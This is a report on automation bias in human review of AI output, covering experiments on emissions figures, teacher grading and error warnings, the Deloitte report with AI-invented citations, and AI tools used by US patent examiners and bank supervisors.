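The students relied on the aid when it was wrong, even though they underrated it. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

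### AI figures in company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment that Bengio and his co-authors cite, used a task much closer to an auditor's. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's emissions from its own operations in 2020. Participants had to accept the figure or mark it as incorrect.

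The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work on emissions data. Each participant checked ten figures, and the results come from the last seven, four of which were wrong.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Correct number, but for another year or category of emissions | About 77% |
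| Number that did not meet the task's definition of a valid figure | 31% |

Anyone who compares the figure with the table can see a wrong digit or a wrong column. To catch the remaining error, participants had to apply rules that the researchers had explained in a tutorial and repeated at the bottom of every screen. A valid figure had to cover the whole company, for instance, not just some of its sites. Participants would have caught half of these errors by tossing a coin, so a rate of 31% means that most of them looked at a wrong figure and judged it to be right instead of guessing.

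Not knowing the rules also led people to reject correct output. Only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure in one table, where recognising that it was right required knowing that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. These percentages come from very few tables, and other examples might have given quite different ones.

A qualified auditor would probably catch more errors of this kind than an online worker. Auditors should also worry about these errors most, since software can check digits and columns automatically. If an AI tool copies a lease payment correctly from the contract but applies the wrong accounting treatment, comparing the number with the contract will not reveal the mistake.

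### What made the checkers better or worse

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable attitude accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more of the correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Scepticism improved overall accuracy partly because more than half of the figures were wrong, and it might well lower accuracy with a tool that is rarely wrong.

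Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This made them miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The abstract of the later journal version of *Bias in the Loop* reports the additional missed errors but not the accuracy result.

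The extra step is still a bad idea for an office mainly concerned with missed errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct what the first rejects, so that rejecting a figure never creates more work for the person who rejects it.

Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals who could lose a licence would behave. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that errors did not usually make them look harder.

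The experiment had no group that read the tables without an AI figure, so unlike the flight simulation, it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

### Marks from a colleague or an AI

Teachers resemble professional reviewers more than online workers do, because they judge other people's work as part of their job. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI grading system had.

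The mark was always 5, which was wrong by three points. It was too harsh for some teachers' student, who had four of the five answers right and deserved 8. It was too lenient for the other teachers' student, who had one answer right and deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 for those who thought it came from a colleague. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the estimated gap to 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's figure. When the mark was too lenient, teachers were 1.81 points away with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

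The label matters less than the 22% suggests, because most of the error that teachers left in place had nothing to do with AI. Even when they thought a colleague had made the error, they left nearly half of a harsh one and almost two-thirds of a lenient one uncorrected. Some teachers may have disagreed that five answers deserve equal credit, but the gap between the labels persisted when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. The main result is an average distance, so it doesn't show how many teachers missed the error and how many saw it but corrected only part of it.

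In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says people defer to an AI only when it is strict because they read strictness as competence. The teachers' ratings support this only weakly. They rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, although by less when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

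If officials behave like these teachers, they would leave an AI's unjustified penalty in place more often than a colleague's, which would harm the people they assess. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

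### How little auditors and officials have been tested

Very few published experiments have planted errors in AI output and given it to practising auditors, tax officials or safety inspectors. The valuation experiments on auditors used AI evidence that was meant to be sound, and the field studies of inspectors planted no errors. The mammography experiment did test professionals on wrong output, but radiologists read images rather than files of documents.

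The closest large experiment on professionals checking documents involved researchers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published study's results and look for errors in its code. The organisers already knew of errors in these studies, such as badly merged data or a variable defined differently from how the article described it. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human guidance.

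Teams with an AI assistant and teams without AI reproduced the results about equally often (91% and 94% of the time), but the teams without AI found more of the major errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports a difference of 0.7 major errors per team. The errors were in other people's work rather than the AI's output, so the study does not directly test overreliance. But the task resembles an auditor's work with an AI assistant, and the assistant apparently made teams worse at finding major errors. The teams worked in 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then.

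A much smaller test with newer models gave the opposite result. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the developers of an AI system for scientific research planted errors in a paper the system had written and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the system's research records and an AI "audit agent" that could search them, and found an average of 3.5.

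Eight people are too few to give a reliable estimate, and the developers were testing their own product. The test also can't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the extra records. Still, the group without the agent reported 21 problems in total, only one of which matched a planted error. These reviewers were looking hard for problems rather than passively accepting the paper, and some of the others they found may have been real faults.

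Access to the underlying records also seems to matter when the reviewer is an AI. In a separate test, the developers had AI auditors look for false claims in research reports. They scored the auditors from 0 to 1, rewarding them for finding false claims and penalising wrong accusations. On reports from the developers' own system, the best auditor scored 0.965 when it could consult the research records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

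*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a similar test on drafts about companies' financial statements. An AI reviewer could look up lines of the statement, and nine lookups covered everything. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may respond to the same choice differently, but they also cannot detect a plausible wrong number without opening the source.

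### Invented sources in a Deloitte review

The accounting firm Deloitte failed to catch errors that an AI model had introduced into a report, though anyone could have found them by looking for the sources. The Australian government had hired Deloitte to carry out an independent assurance review of a system meant to stop people abusing welfare benefits. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, the published report cited studies that did not exist, misquoted a judge and included a fake reference to a court decision.

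An expert in welfare law noticed the errors in Deloitte's review after publication. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The government said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

A reviewer with a reason to search can discover in a few minutes, without special knowledge, that a study doesn't exist. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of wrong digits, but they had the right table in front of them and were asked whether the figure was correct. Someone reading a finished report sees a footnote in the usual format and has to decide to look it up. The outside expert probably knew the welfare-law literature well enough to find the references odd without searching.

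The Deloitte case shows that such errors can get past a large professional firm, but not how often they do. Nobody outside Deloitte knows how many invented references its staff removed before publication, and false references that nobody notices do not make the news. Hom (2026) writes in *AI Output*, on an internal auditors' website, that a few well-known accounting firms have published material that AI had made up, including nonexistent sources that human reviewers did not catch.

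David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, says in Accounting Today's *Humans* that he has not seen many serious AI errors but often sees people forget to check the output at all. If he is right, many errors are missed because nobody checks for them, rather than because reviewers judge poorly. An office could then prevent many of these misses by requiring someone to open every cited source and record having done so.

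### Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people is the easiest remedy, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that awareness of automation bias is useful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants played doctors who diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the cells were split 60/40 between the two colours. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

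| What participants were told | Errors on those samples with the AI on | Errors on such samples after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
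| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Participants who were told the AI was "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those told nothing, though the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more. Those who received the warning did just as well on the samples where the AI was right. They also made fewer errors than participants told the AI was "80% correct", which means the same thing, but this difference was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute cite it in recommending that developers emphasise the error rate.

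The general warning told people that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. It reduced errors by over 40% in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on, even though both used the same wording and task. People who never had the AI made errors on 4% of the samples in question. The warned group made eight times as many, so most of the extra errors remained despite the warning.

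Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment helped people once the AI was off, because unwarned participants still did significantly worse than those who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. It is more certain that the AI's influence outlasted its use, since unwarned participants kept repeating its mistake on samples they could easily have classified correctly.

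Telling people that an AI tool can make mistakes may help so little because they already know it. In the first experiment, the participants who were told nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still made the most errors. The students in the flight simulation had been told that their aid could fail, and thought it failed more often than it did. Knowing how often a tool is wrong doesn't help a reviewer identify which outputs are wrong. A warning might be more useful if it described the kind of case where the tool fails, such as leases with unusual terms, but these experiments did not test such a warning.

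Megalokonomou also thinks that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She and her co-authors are developing training that shows teachers how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. They have not yet reported whether it works.

### Planting errors in live work

Offices could also use the researchers' method on their own staff. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the team. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in the same article that "your brain will tune out" in this kind of job, and planted errors would give reviewers something to find. The article contains no evidence that Coney's proposal improves detection.

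Planting errors is more useful as a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a tax office plants 200 errors among its AI findings over a year, and officials catch 140 of them (70%) along with 35 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the 35 are also about 70% of the total, so there were about 50 genuine errors and officials missed about 15. The office could not have estimated the number missed from its ordinary records.

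The estimate depends heavily on which errors the office plants. Swapped digits are the easiest to make up, and participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of them. If the tool's genuine errors are mostly misapplied rules, officials might catch only 31% of those. An office that planted swapped digits would then calculate that officials had missed about eight genuine errors, when the real number was closer to 78. It would get a better estimate by collecting mistakes the tool has actually made, including those found on appeal, and planting copies of them in other files.

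Planted errors are less useful for judging individuals. An official who catches 14 of 20 scores 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Results for a whole office are much more precise, which is a good reason to share results anonymously, as Coney suggests, and not to rank people by them. The office also has to keep a list of the errors it planted and remove any that reviewers miss before the finding reaches a taxpayer.

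It is unknown whether planted errors make reviewers more alert to genuine ones. Beck and colleagues give a small reason to doubt it. The half of their participants who first saw three wrong figures caught no more of the later errors than those who first saw three correct ones. But there is no sign that anyone told them the first three were wrong. An office that showed officials each error they had missed might get a better result.

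Planting wrong findings also tests only for commission errors. To test for omission errors, an office would have to hide a correct warning and see whether the reviewer finds the problem anyway, similar to the flight simulation in which the aid gave no warning. This is harder to arrange, because the office needs a file with a problem it already knows about. It must also restore the warning before the case closes, or the test could let a real problem through.

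## Patent examiners and AI search and classification

Patent examiners are especially exposed to omission errors, because they search for documents that may or may not exist. If an examiner misses an earlier publication that should have blocked a patent, the file looks the same as if no such publication existed. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given its examiners AI search tools since 2021. The agency knows how often examiners use the tools, but not whether the tools help them find better documents.

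### Prior art and the document nobody finds

Prior art is information that was already public, such as older patents, published applications and scientific articles. Examiners compare it with an application's claims, which define what the patent would cover. Suppose a company claims a travel mug with a lid that changes colour when the drink is too hot. If an earlier publication describes such a mug, the claim is not new. The claim also fails if one publication describes the mug, another describes a baby bottle with a colour-changing cap, and combining the two would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The examiner therefore has to search for other kinds of products as well as mugs.

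A wrong rejection is easier to discover than a wrong grant. An examiner who rejects a claim has to explain why, and the applicant can read the cited documents and argue. But an applicant who receives a patent has no reason to look for a document that would invalidate it. A wrong grant harms competitors, who may pay for a licence they don't need or drop a product, and who learn of the mistake only if they pay for their own search.

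GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid. This is not the examiners' error rate, because few patents reach court, weak ones may be more likely to get there, and a patent can be invalid for reasons unrelated to prior art. USPTO specialists also review a random sample of finished decisions, including how complete the search was, but they can count a missed document only if they find it themselves.

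### What each tool gives the examiner

The office's AI tools differ in what they need from the examiner and what they return:

| Tool | What it works from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| More Like This Document (2021) | A document the examiner has already found | Similar documents |
| Similarity Search (2022) | Text from the application | A ranked list of similar patent documents |
| DesignVision (2025) | An image of a product's design | Designs that look similar |
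| Automated search pilot (2025–26) | The application's text and classification, before examination starts | Up to ten ranked documents, sent to the applicant |
| Automated classification | The application's text | Labels showing which technical categories the claims belong to |

The USPTO introduced Similarity Search to supplement other search methods, and examiners are free to ignore its results. They can also tell it to give more weight to chosen parts of the application. Its ranked list doesn't reveal the gaps in its coverage. The tool returns only patent documents, so an examiner still has to search scientific journals separately. The law firm OBWB points out in *AI Use at the USPTO* that the tool uses the application's text but not its drawings, which often explain a mechanical invention better than the text does.

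A ranking also only puts documents in order, so the first result may describe the same invention or may just be the closest of many irrelevant patents. Even if nothing in the list is close, a close document may therefore still exist.

### The automated search pilot

In October 2025 the USPTO began testing a search that ran before an examiner took up an application. Applicants who joined the test received a notice listing up to ten documents. According to the USPTO, they could then amend their claims, postpone the examination, withdraw the application for a partial refund, or do nothing.

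Few applicants joined the pilot. The USPTO originally planned to accept petitions until 20 April 2026, or until each of its technology centres had at least 200 applications in the pilot. In March it raised the target to 3,200 applications and waived the $450 fee. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) reports that by 16 April the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, filling 2.4% of the places. The USPTO then extended the deadline to 1 June to gather more information, and has since closed the pilot.

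IPWatchdog attributes the low numbers to patent lawyers' doubts about the quality of the results. One attorney who had received a notice complained that three of the ten documents were barely relevant and that the other seven "missed the mark by miles". But one application can't show how well the tool works in general, and most of those who stayed away had never seen a notice. They may have had other reasons. Applicants had to petition on the day they filed, and attorneys told S&P Global (2025) that they were worried about transparency. Some may not have wanted a list of documents that could count against them in a file that would later become public.

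The pilot's stated aims were to see how applicants reacted and whether the office could produce such notices on a large scale. It did not test whether examiners relied on the AI. Examiners had to consider the listed documents in the same way as others in the office's search files, but had to cite one only if they used it to reject a claim.

The files could still provide some evidence about reliance, because each contains the AI's list and will eventually contain the examiner's citations. A researcher could count how often examiners rejected claims using a listed document and how often they found a closer one elsewhere. Files in which the examiner cited none of the ten listed documents would be harder to interpret, because they would look the same whether the examiner had read and dismissed the documents or never opened them.

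### An application worded to mislead the search

Applicants choose the words the search tool relies on, and they have reasons to choose unhelpful ones. In a USPTO survey quoted by the GAO, examiners complained that applicants write first claims so broad that they obscure the invention, then amend them heavily. For example, the maker of a travel mug might claim a "portable thermal vessel with an indicating closure". A tool that matches wording would then favour patents on vessels and closures over a relevant patent on baby bottles.

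In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) studied what they call "input incompleteness", where a tool makes its prediction from text that lacks something important, sometimes because the applicant left it out on purpose. The participants in their experiment, who were novices and not working examiners, used a machine-learning tool to search for prior art on a patent application worded to mislead the tool. Some of them had guidance from an expert.

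Allen and Choudhury cite a patent search experiment as evidence that expertise helps people use AI. The tool in that experiment was biased towards documents worded like the claims, and people needed expertise in the field to find the most relevant prior art.

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal found that computer skills also mattered, and that people need skills suited to the generation of technology they are using. Computer skills and specialist knowledge probably help in different ways. Someone who is good with the software may know how to rewrite a query that returns poor results, but not that bottle makers solved the problem years before mug makers. A specialist may know this and still struggle to make the tool search for it. If so, a patent office can't replace its engineers and chemists with people who are merely good at using AI, and its veterans may need training to get much from the tool.

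The experiment is good evidence that a search tool can cause omission errors when its user doesn't know the field. It is weaker evidence about examiners, who have the expertise the novices lacked but also have their own search habits. Because the researchers used a deliberately difficult application, the results don't show how often misleading wording makes a search fail in practice. Language models have also improved greatly since 2020 and are better at matching documents by meaning, so searches that use them may succeed despite some misleading wording, but applicants can use the same models to write more misleading applications.

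### Applications that reach the wrong examiner

Expertise helps only if the application reaches an examiner who has it, and that depends on how the application is classified before any search. The USPTO uses the Cooperative Patent Classification, a hierarchy that runs from broad areas such as "human necessities" down to narrow ones such as ice-cream makers with a rotating container. One application can carry dozens of classification symbols. The office uses them to help choose an examiner, and the examiner uses them to help choose which documents to search, so one wrong symbol can lead to the wrong examiner and a search of the wrong documents.

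People misclassify many patent applications. The USPTO pays two contractors to classify new applications and allows them an error rate of 10%. Between March 2021 and December 2022, their average error rates were 19% and 27%, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023). The USPTO accepted the work anyway to avoid delaying examinations. An AI system that misclassified 15% of applications would make fewer errors than either contractor, although its errors might be more alike.

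The patent office has struggled to build an AI tool that classifies applications. Its first tool was supposed to assign classification symbols and mark those that describe what the applicant claims, but only the marking went into use. The office hired a contractor in October 2022 to develop a better system and had not released it by August 2024. In the inspector general's 2024 survey of examiners, only 56% of respondents knew that AI was doing the marking. The rest were unlikely to be watching for its mistakes, even though primary examiners must personally review an application's classification.

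Trademark classification has gone better. In March 2026 the office introduced Class ACT, an AI tool that immediately assigns categories to trademark applications, a job that used to take several months. Lawyers at the office still review its output. IPWatchdog attributes the tool's smoother start to classification having clear inputs and answers that people can verify. But the trouble with patent classification suggests this explanation is incomplete.

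In October 2020 the USPTO began using an algorithm to assign applications to examiners. It compared the marked classification symbols on each new application with those on applications the examiner had handled before. Some examiners protested that they were receiving work they were not qualified to do. In August 2022 the office paused the change and returned to an older classification.

One goal had been to send each application to the right examiner. When the inspector general asked how the office monitored this, an official answered that it had succeeded if the examiner did not try to have the application rerouted. But in a USPTO survey, examiners reported that the time reassignment took discouraged them from trying, and that they often went ahead with unfamiliar subjects, which would count as successes by the official's measure. The same problem arises with any AI tool whose developers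 treat a lack of objections as agreement.

In groups of examiners with relatively many challenges, the inspector general found that 886 examiners had disputed 87,384 items, such as a symbol they wanted marked or unmarked. That many disputes is far from blind acceptance, but it's hard to know how many of the objections were right. Examiners gave no explanation for 8,580 items, and supervisors turned down 5,899 without explaining why. Disputes could also be slow. For the 17 applications with more than four challenges, an average of 399 days passed between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last.

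If the office grants a misclassified application, the patent becomes prior art filed in the wrong category. The GAO notes that later examiners who search by category may not find it, while those who search the wrong category have one more irrelevant document to read. European examiners who search by classification symbol could also miss it, because the European Patent Office agreed in 2010 to create the classification system jointly with the USPTO.

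AI search could reduce this damage, because a tool that compares text can find a document regardless of its classification symbol. The protection may be only partial, because the pilot's tool used an application's classification as well as its text, and the USPTO trained the underlying models on data that included past classifications and citations. The models may therefore have learned from some of the mistakes they could help examiners avoid.

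### Counting searches instead of finds

By September 2023 examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with the AI search features. This sounds like heavy use, but the office receives about half a million applications a year, so it amounts to little more than one query per application over two years. (Similarity Search was available for only the second of them.)

*USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), a report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, criticises the USPTO for tracking how many examiners use the AI tools but not whether their searches improve. An official said the USPTO had broadly defined success as getting the tool released. The USPTO had spent about $71.5m on AI search by July 2024 and could not say whether the tool provided the intended benefit. The GAO also found that the USPTO had not assessed whether the features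 helped examiners identify more appropriate prior art. An official told the inspector general that the USPTO had begun collecting information on whether the searches were more comprehensive.

Examiners were unenthusiastic about the AI search features. Among those in the inspector general's survey who had used the features, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners responded, so the results may not represent the rest. In the USPTO's surveys from 2023, examiners reported that the AI tools prolonged their work and were not yet useful.

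These complaints make widespread blind trust unlikely, but examiners who dislike a tool can still rely on it too much. The complaints also do not show that examiners rely on it too little, since examiners are right to ignore a poor tool. To judge whether examiners rely on the tool appropriately, the office would need to know how often it finds a decisive document that they miss, and how often they find one that it misses.

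Even a measured improvement in search results could hide automation bias. Suppose 100 applications each have one document that should defeat them. Examiners working alone find 70 of these documents, and the AI tool finds 75. If the tool's misses are unrelated to the examiners' misses, examiners who search fully with both methods should find about 92. If they stop once they have seen the AI's results, they will find 75. The office would see a rise from 70 to 75 and could reasonably report that AI had improved its searches, without knowing that examiners had missed about 17 documents they would have found by also doing their own full search.

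The USPTO has run a test that it could adapt to measure examiners' overreliance on AI tools. In 2024, a research unit of 36 experienced examiners studied the lists of earlier documents that applicants have to submit. One group searched for prior art before looking at the applicant's list. The other read the list only after deciding whether the invention was patentable. In preliminary results reported by the GAO, about 93% of the second group did not change their decision after reading the list.

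The result could mean that the lists contained little of importance, or that people who have made up their minds are reluctant to change them. A version with AI results would need independent specialists to judge whether each list contained a document that should have changed the decision. It would also need a third group who saw the AI's list first, to test whether having it makes examiners search less.

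### From ranked lists to agents

The office wants AI to do more. Its backlog of unexamined applications peaked at almost 838,000 in January 2025, and it aimed to cut that to about 688,000 by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to testimony by its director, John Squires (2026). New Kerala's *AI to Power Major US Patent System Overhaul, Says USPTO Chief* reports that he has called AI a "superpower" for examiners that can find prior art in seconds. His claim seems to conflict with the 2023 surveys, in which examiners reported that the AI tools slowed them down, though the tools may have improved since then.

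By mid-2025 the office had also introduced a chatbot called Scout. *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (Washington Technology, 2025) describes it as one of several programmes meant to streamline employees' work. In October 2026 Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (quoted in Graham, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, 2026).

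AI agents could change what examiners can check. With Similarity Search, an examiner sees the candidate documents and decides which ones matter. If an agent instead read the documents and reported that none defeated the claims, the examiner could test that conclusion only by opening documents the agent had dismissed or searching for ones it had not found. Better agents may well miss fewer documents than examiners do now, but the office would struggle to show this because it has no published baseline for how many its examiners miss.

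The USPTO may also have fewer examiners who can spot a bad search. MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention* reports a November 2026 GAO warning that progress on the backlog had increased workloads and may have led more examiners to leave. Their replacements would start closer to the novices in Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal's experiment, who needed an expert's knowledge to find what the tool had missed.

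## Bank examiners and automated supervisory warnings

Bank examiners increasingly use software that flags unusual figures, warns of trouble or summarises documents. They can wrongly restrict a healthy bank because of a false warning, or feel reassured about a failing one because no warning appeared. Studies of US bank ratings suggest that examiners have information that simple models lack, especially shortly before a failure, but that models better predict trouble several years ahead.

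### From quarterly reports to closing a bank

Every quarter, an American bank files a Call Report, a standard set of data on its income, loans and capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Supervisors use these reports to monitor the bank between on-site examinations, which a lead examiner and a team carry out every 12 or 18 months. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) explains that on these visits the team reads further documents, reviews the loans and meets the bank's managers.

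The examiner then rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known together as CAMELS. The examiner also gives an overall rating, and no formula determines how the six ratings combine. A bank with an overall rating of 3 or worse faces much stricter supervision. The rating also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

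When examiners find problems, they may begin by getting the bank to commit informally to fixing them, then move to a formal order or the removal of senior managers. In the worst cases, supervisors close the bank, usually by selling it to another one.

Examiners can use software at any stage before that. An early-warning model uses reported data to estimate which banks are likely to get into trouble, and an anomaly flag marks a figure that looks wrong. Text tools search a bank's papers, summarise them or draft part of the examiner's report.

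### What the examiner sees

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has built an unusually wide range of these tools. PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors* cites an ECB official who counted 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national supervisors. According to the consultancy iason, Athena searches and summarises documents, Navi draws diagrams of complex ownership structures, and Delphi looks for early signs of risk in market and social media data. Delphi is now used across European banking supervision, according to ecbwatch's *AI Principles*.

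iason describes the ECB's tools as supporting human judgement, and the ECB itself says its reforms are giving the teams that supervise each bank more power to exercise judgement. A supervisor can therefore presumably disregard a Delphi warning. That freedom may mean little if dismissing a warning requires a long justification and accepting it requires none.

The US agency that supervises credit unions uses AI to predict the figures in their Call Reports and flag any that fall outside the predicted range, according to the GAO. Staff then ask the credit union to check the flagged figure and correct it if necessary. The agency also uses AI to predict whether larger credit unions would run short of capital under various economic conditions, and examiners weigh this prediction against other information before they act. Examiners have less evidence for overriding these capital predictions, because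 a prediction about a recession that has not happened is much harder to test than a figure that can easily be checked against the credit union's books.

The Federal Reserve uses AI to search examination documents. Most banks' collections range from 100 to over 1,000 documents, which examiners previously reviewed manually. Officials told the GAO that the search frees examiners for more complex work. However, examiners who read only the passages it returns could make omission errors if the bank has described a problem in unexpected words.

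Every US financial regulator that was using AI in December 2024 told the GAO that staff combined AI output with other information and that AI made no decisions by itself. None was yet using generative AI for supervision. These accounts come from officials and do not show how often examiners override an AI warning.

Supervisors elsewhere have gone further with generative AI. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey of 42 authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, found that supervisors were already using it, mainly for basic work such as summarising documents and drafting inspection reports. One authority was developing a tool to read a bank's board minutes and assess how far each director dominated the discussion, how much opinions differed and the risk to the bank's reputation. An examiner would still need to read the minutes,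 because a director who talks a lot may be bullying the board or be the only one asking difficult questions.

Another authority's tool checks banks' recovery plans, which set out how a bank would survive severe stress. It looks for required elements, gives reasons for its findings and marks what needs further review. Supervisors receive the results in a spreadsheet and make the final evaluation. The reasons should help them catch a mistaken criticism, but if the tool wrongly passes a weak part of the plan, nothing in the spreadsheet prompts them to look at it.

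### How many supervisors use AI

Adoption figures vary widely because surveys count different things. In early 2025, 32 of Prenio's 42 authorities were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were using it. Use was optional for supervisors at most of those 12, and only one authority had a tool that was needed to complete a supervisory process. The main difficulties were inaccurate information and getting staff to accept the tools. Some examiners may therefore rely on the tools too little, or may have good reason to be wary.

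Supervisors' use of AI has since grown quickly. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of 35 authorities used some AI for supervision, up from 24.2% a year earlier. Summarising documents was the most common use, but 45.7% used AI to analyse data, according to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026*. The sample is small, and an authority where a few people summarise reports with AI counts the same as one that uses it to score every bank. A larger survey of 112 authorities, *Making suptech work* (2025), found that only a few had moved supervisory technology from pilots to full use.

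Many supervisors also use the same AI providers as the firms they supervise, which could give both the same blind spots. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 48% of regulators and 76% of the industry used OpenAI's models.

### A false warning and a false silence

Bank failures are so rare that most warnings from even a very good model would be false. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential US data from 2000 to 2023 to measure how well CAMELS ratings predict failure within a year. With one cut-off, the ratings identified about 75% of failing banks and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the others. A looser cut-off raised those figures to close to 90% and about 5%.

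Suppose an AI model did equally well with 10,000 banks, of which 29 fail in a year, roughly the average rate in the study:

| Cut-off for a warning | Failing banks flagged | Failing banks missed | Other banks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 | 7 | up to 100 |
| Loose | 26 | 3 | about 500 |

With the loose cut-off, about 95% of the flagged banks would survive the year. Some of those would still be weak, and others might survive only because supervisors stepped in, so examiners should not dismiss a warning just because the bank survived. They still need to find out which flagged banks are in trouble.

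Suppose the model flags a farm lender after a jump in overdue loans, but the loan file shows that one large borrower caused the jump and has since repaid. An examiner who lowers the bank's rating from 2 to 3 without opening the file makes a commission error. This could be expensive for the bank and its customers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that when a bank's rating is one point worse only because of who examined it, the bank raises its capital ratio by 24% of the typical level within a year and sharply slows its lending. The effects last at least three years. The extra capital would also make the bank look safer at its next examination, so the examiner might never learn that the warning was false.

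An omission error could occur when a bank expands quickly into property lending. New loans have had little time to go bad, so a model based mainly on losses gives no warning. If the examiner takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the bank is sound and rates it 2, the next examination may be 18 months away. By contrast, supervisors examined banks every 177 days on average in the last year before failure, because they had usually noticed the trouble by then.

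With the loose cut-off, about 9,475 banks would receive no warning, and only three of them would fail. An examiner could investigate unflagged banks for a whole career without finding one of the three, and would probably conclude that they could trust the absence of a warning.

### What examiners add to a model

Correia and colleagues also compared the ratings with a statistical model that used financial data such as income, funding and loan growth. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing bank gets a worse score than a randomly chosen surviving one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. These are the results for banks that had not been used to fit the predictions:

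| When the bank failed | Ratings | Financial data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In 2 to 3 years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In 4 to 5 years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Examiners predicted failures slightly better than the model based on financial data when a failure was close, though part of this advantage arose because supervisors also help decide when a failing bank closes. The model did clearly better further ahead, mainly because rapid loan growth often comes before a failure and ratings hardly respond to it. More than half of the ratings that failing banks held in their last five years were a 1 or a 2.

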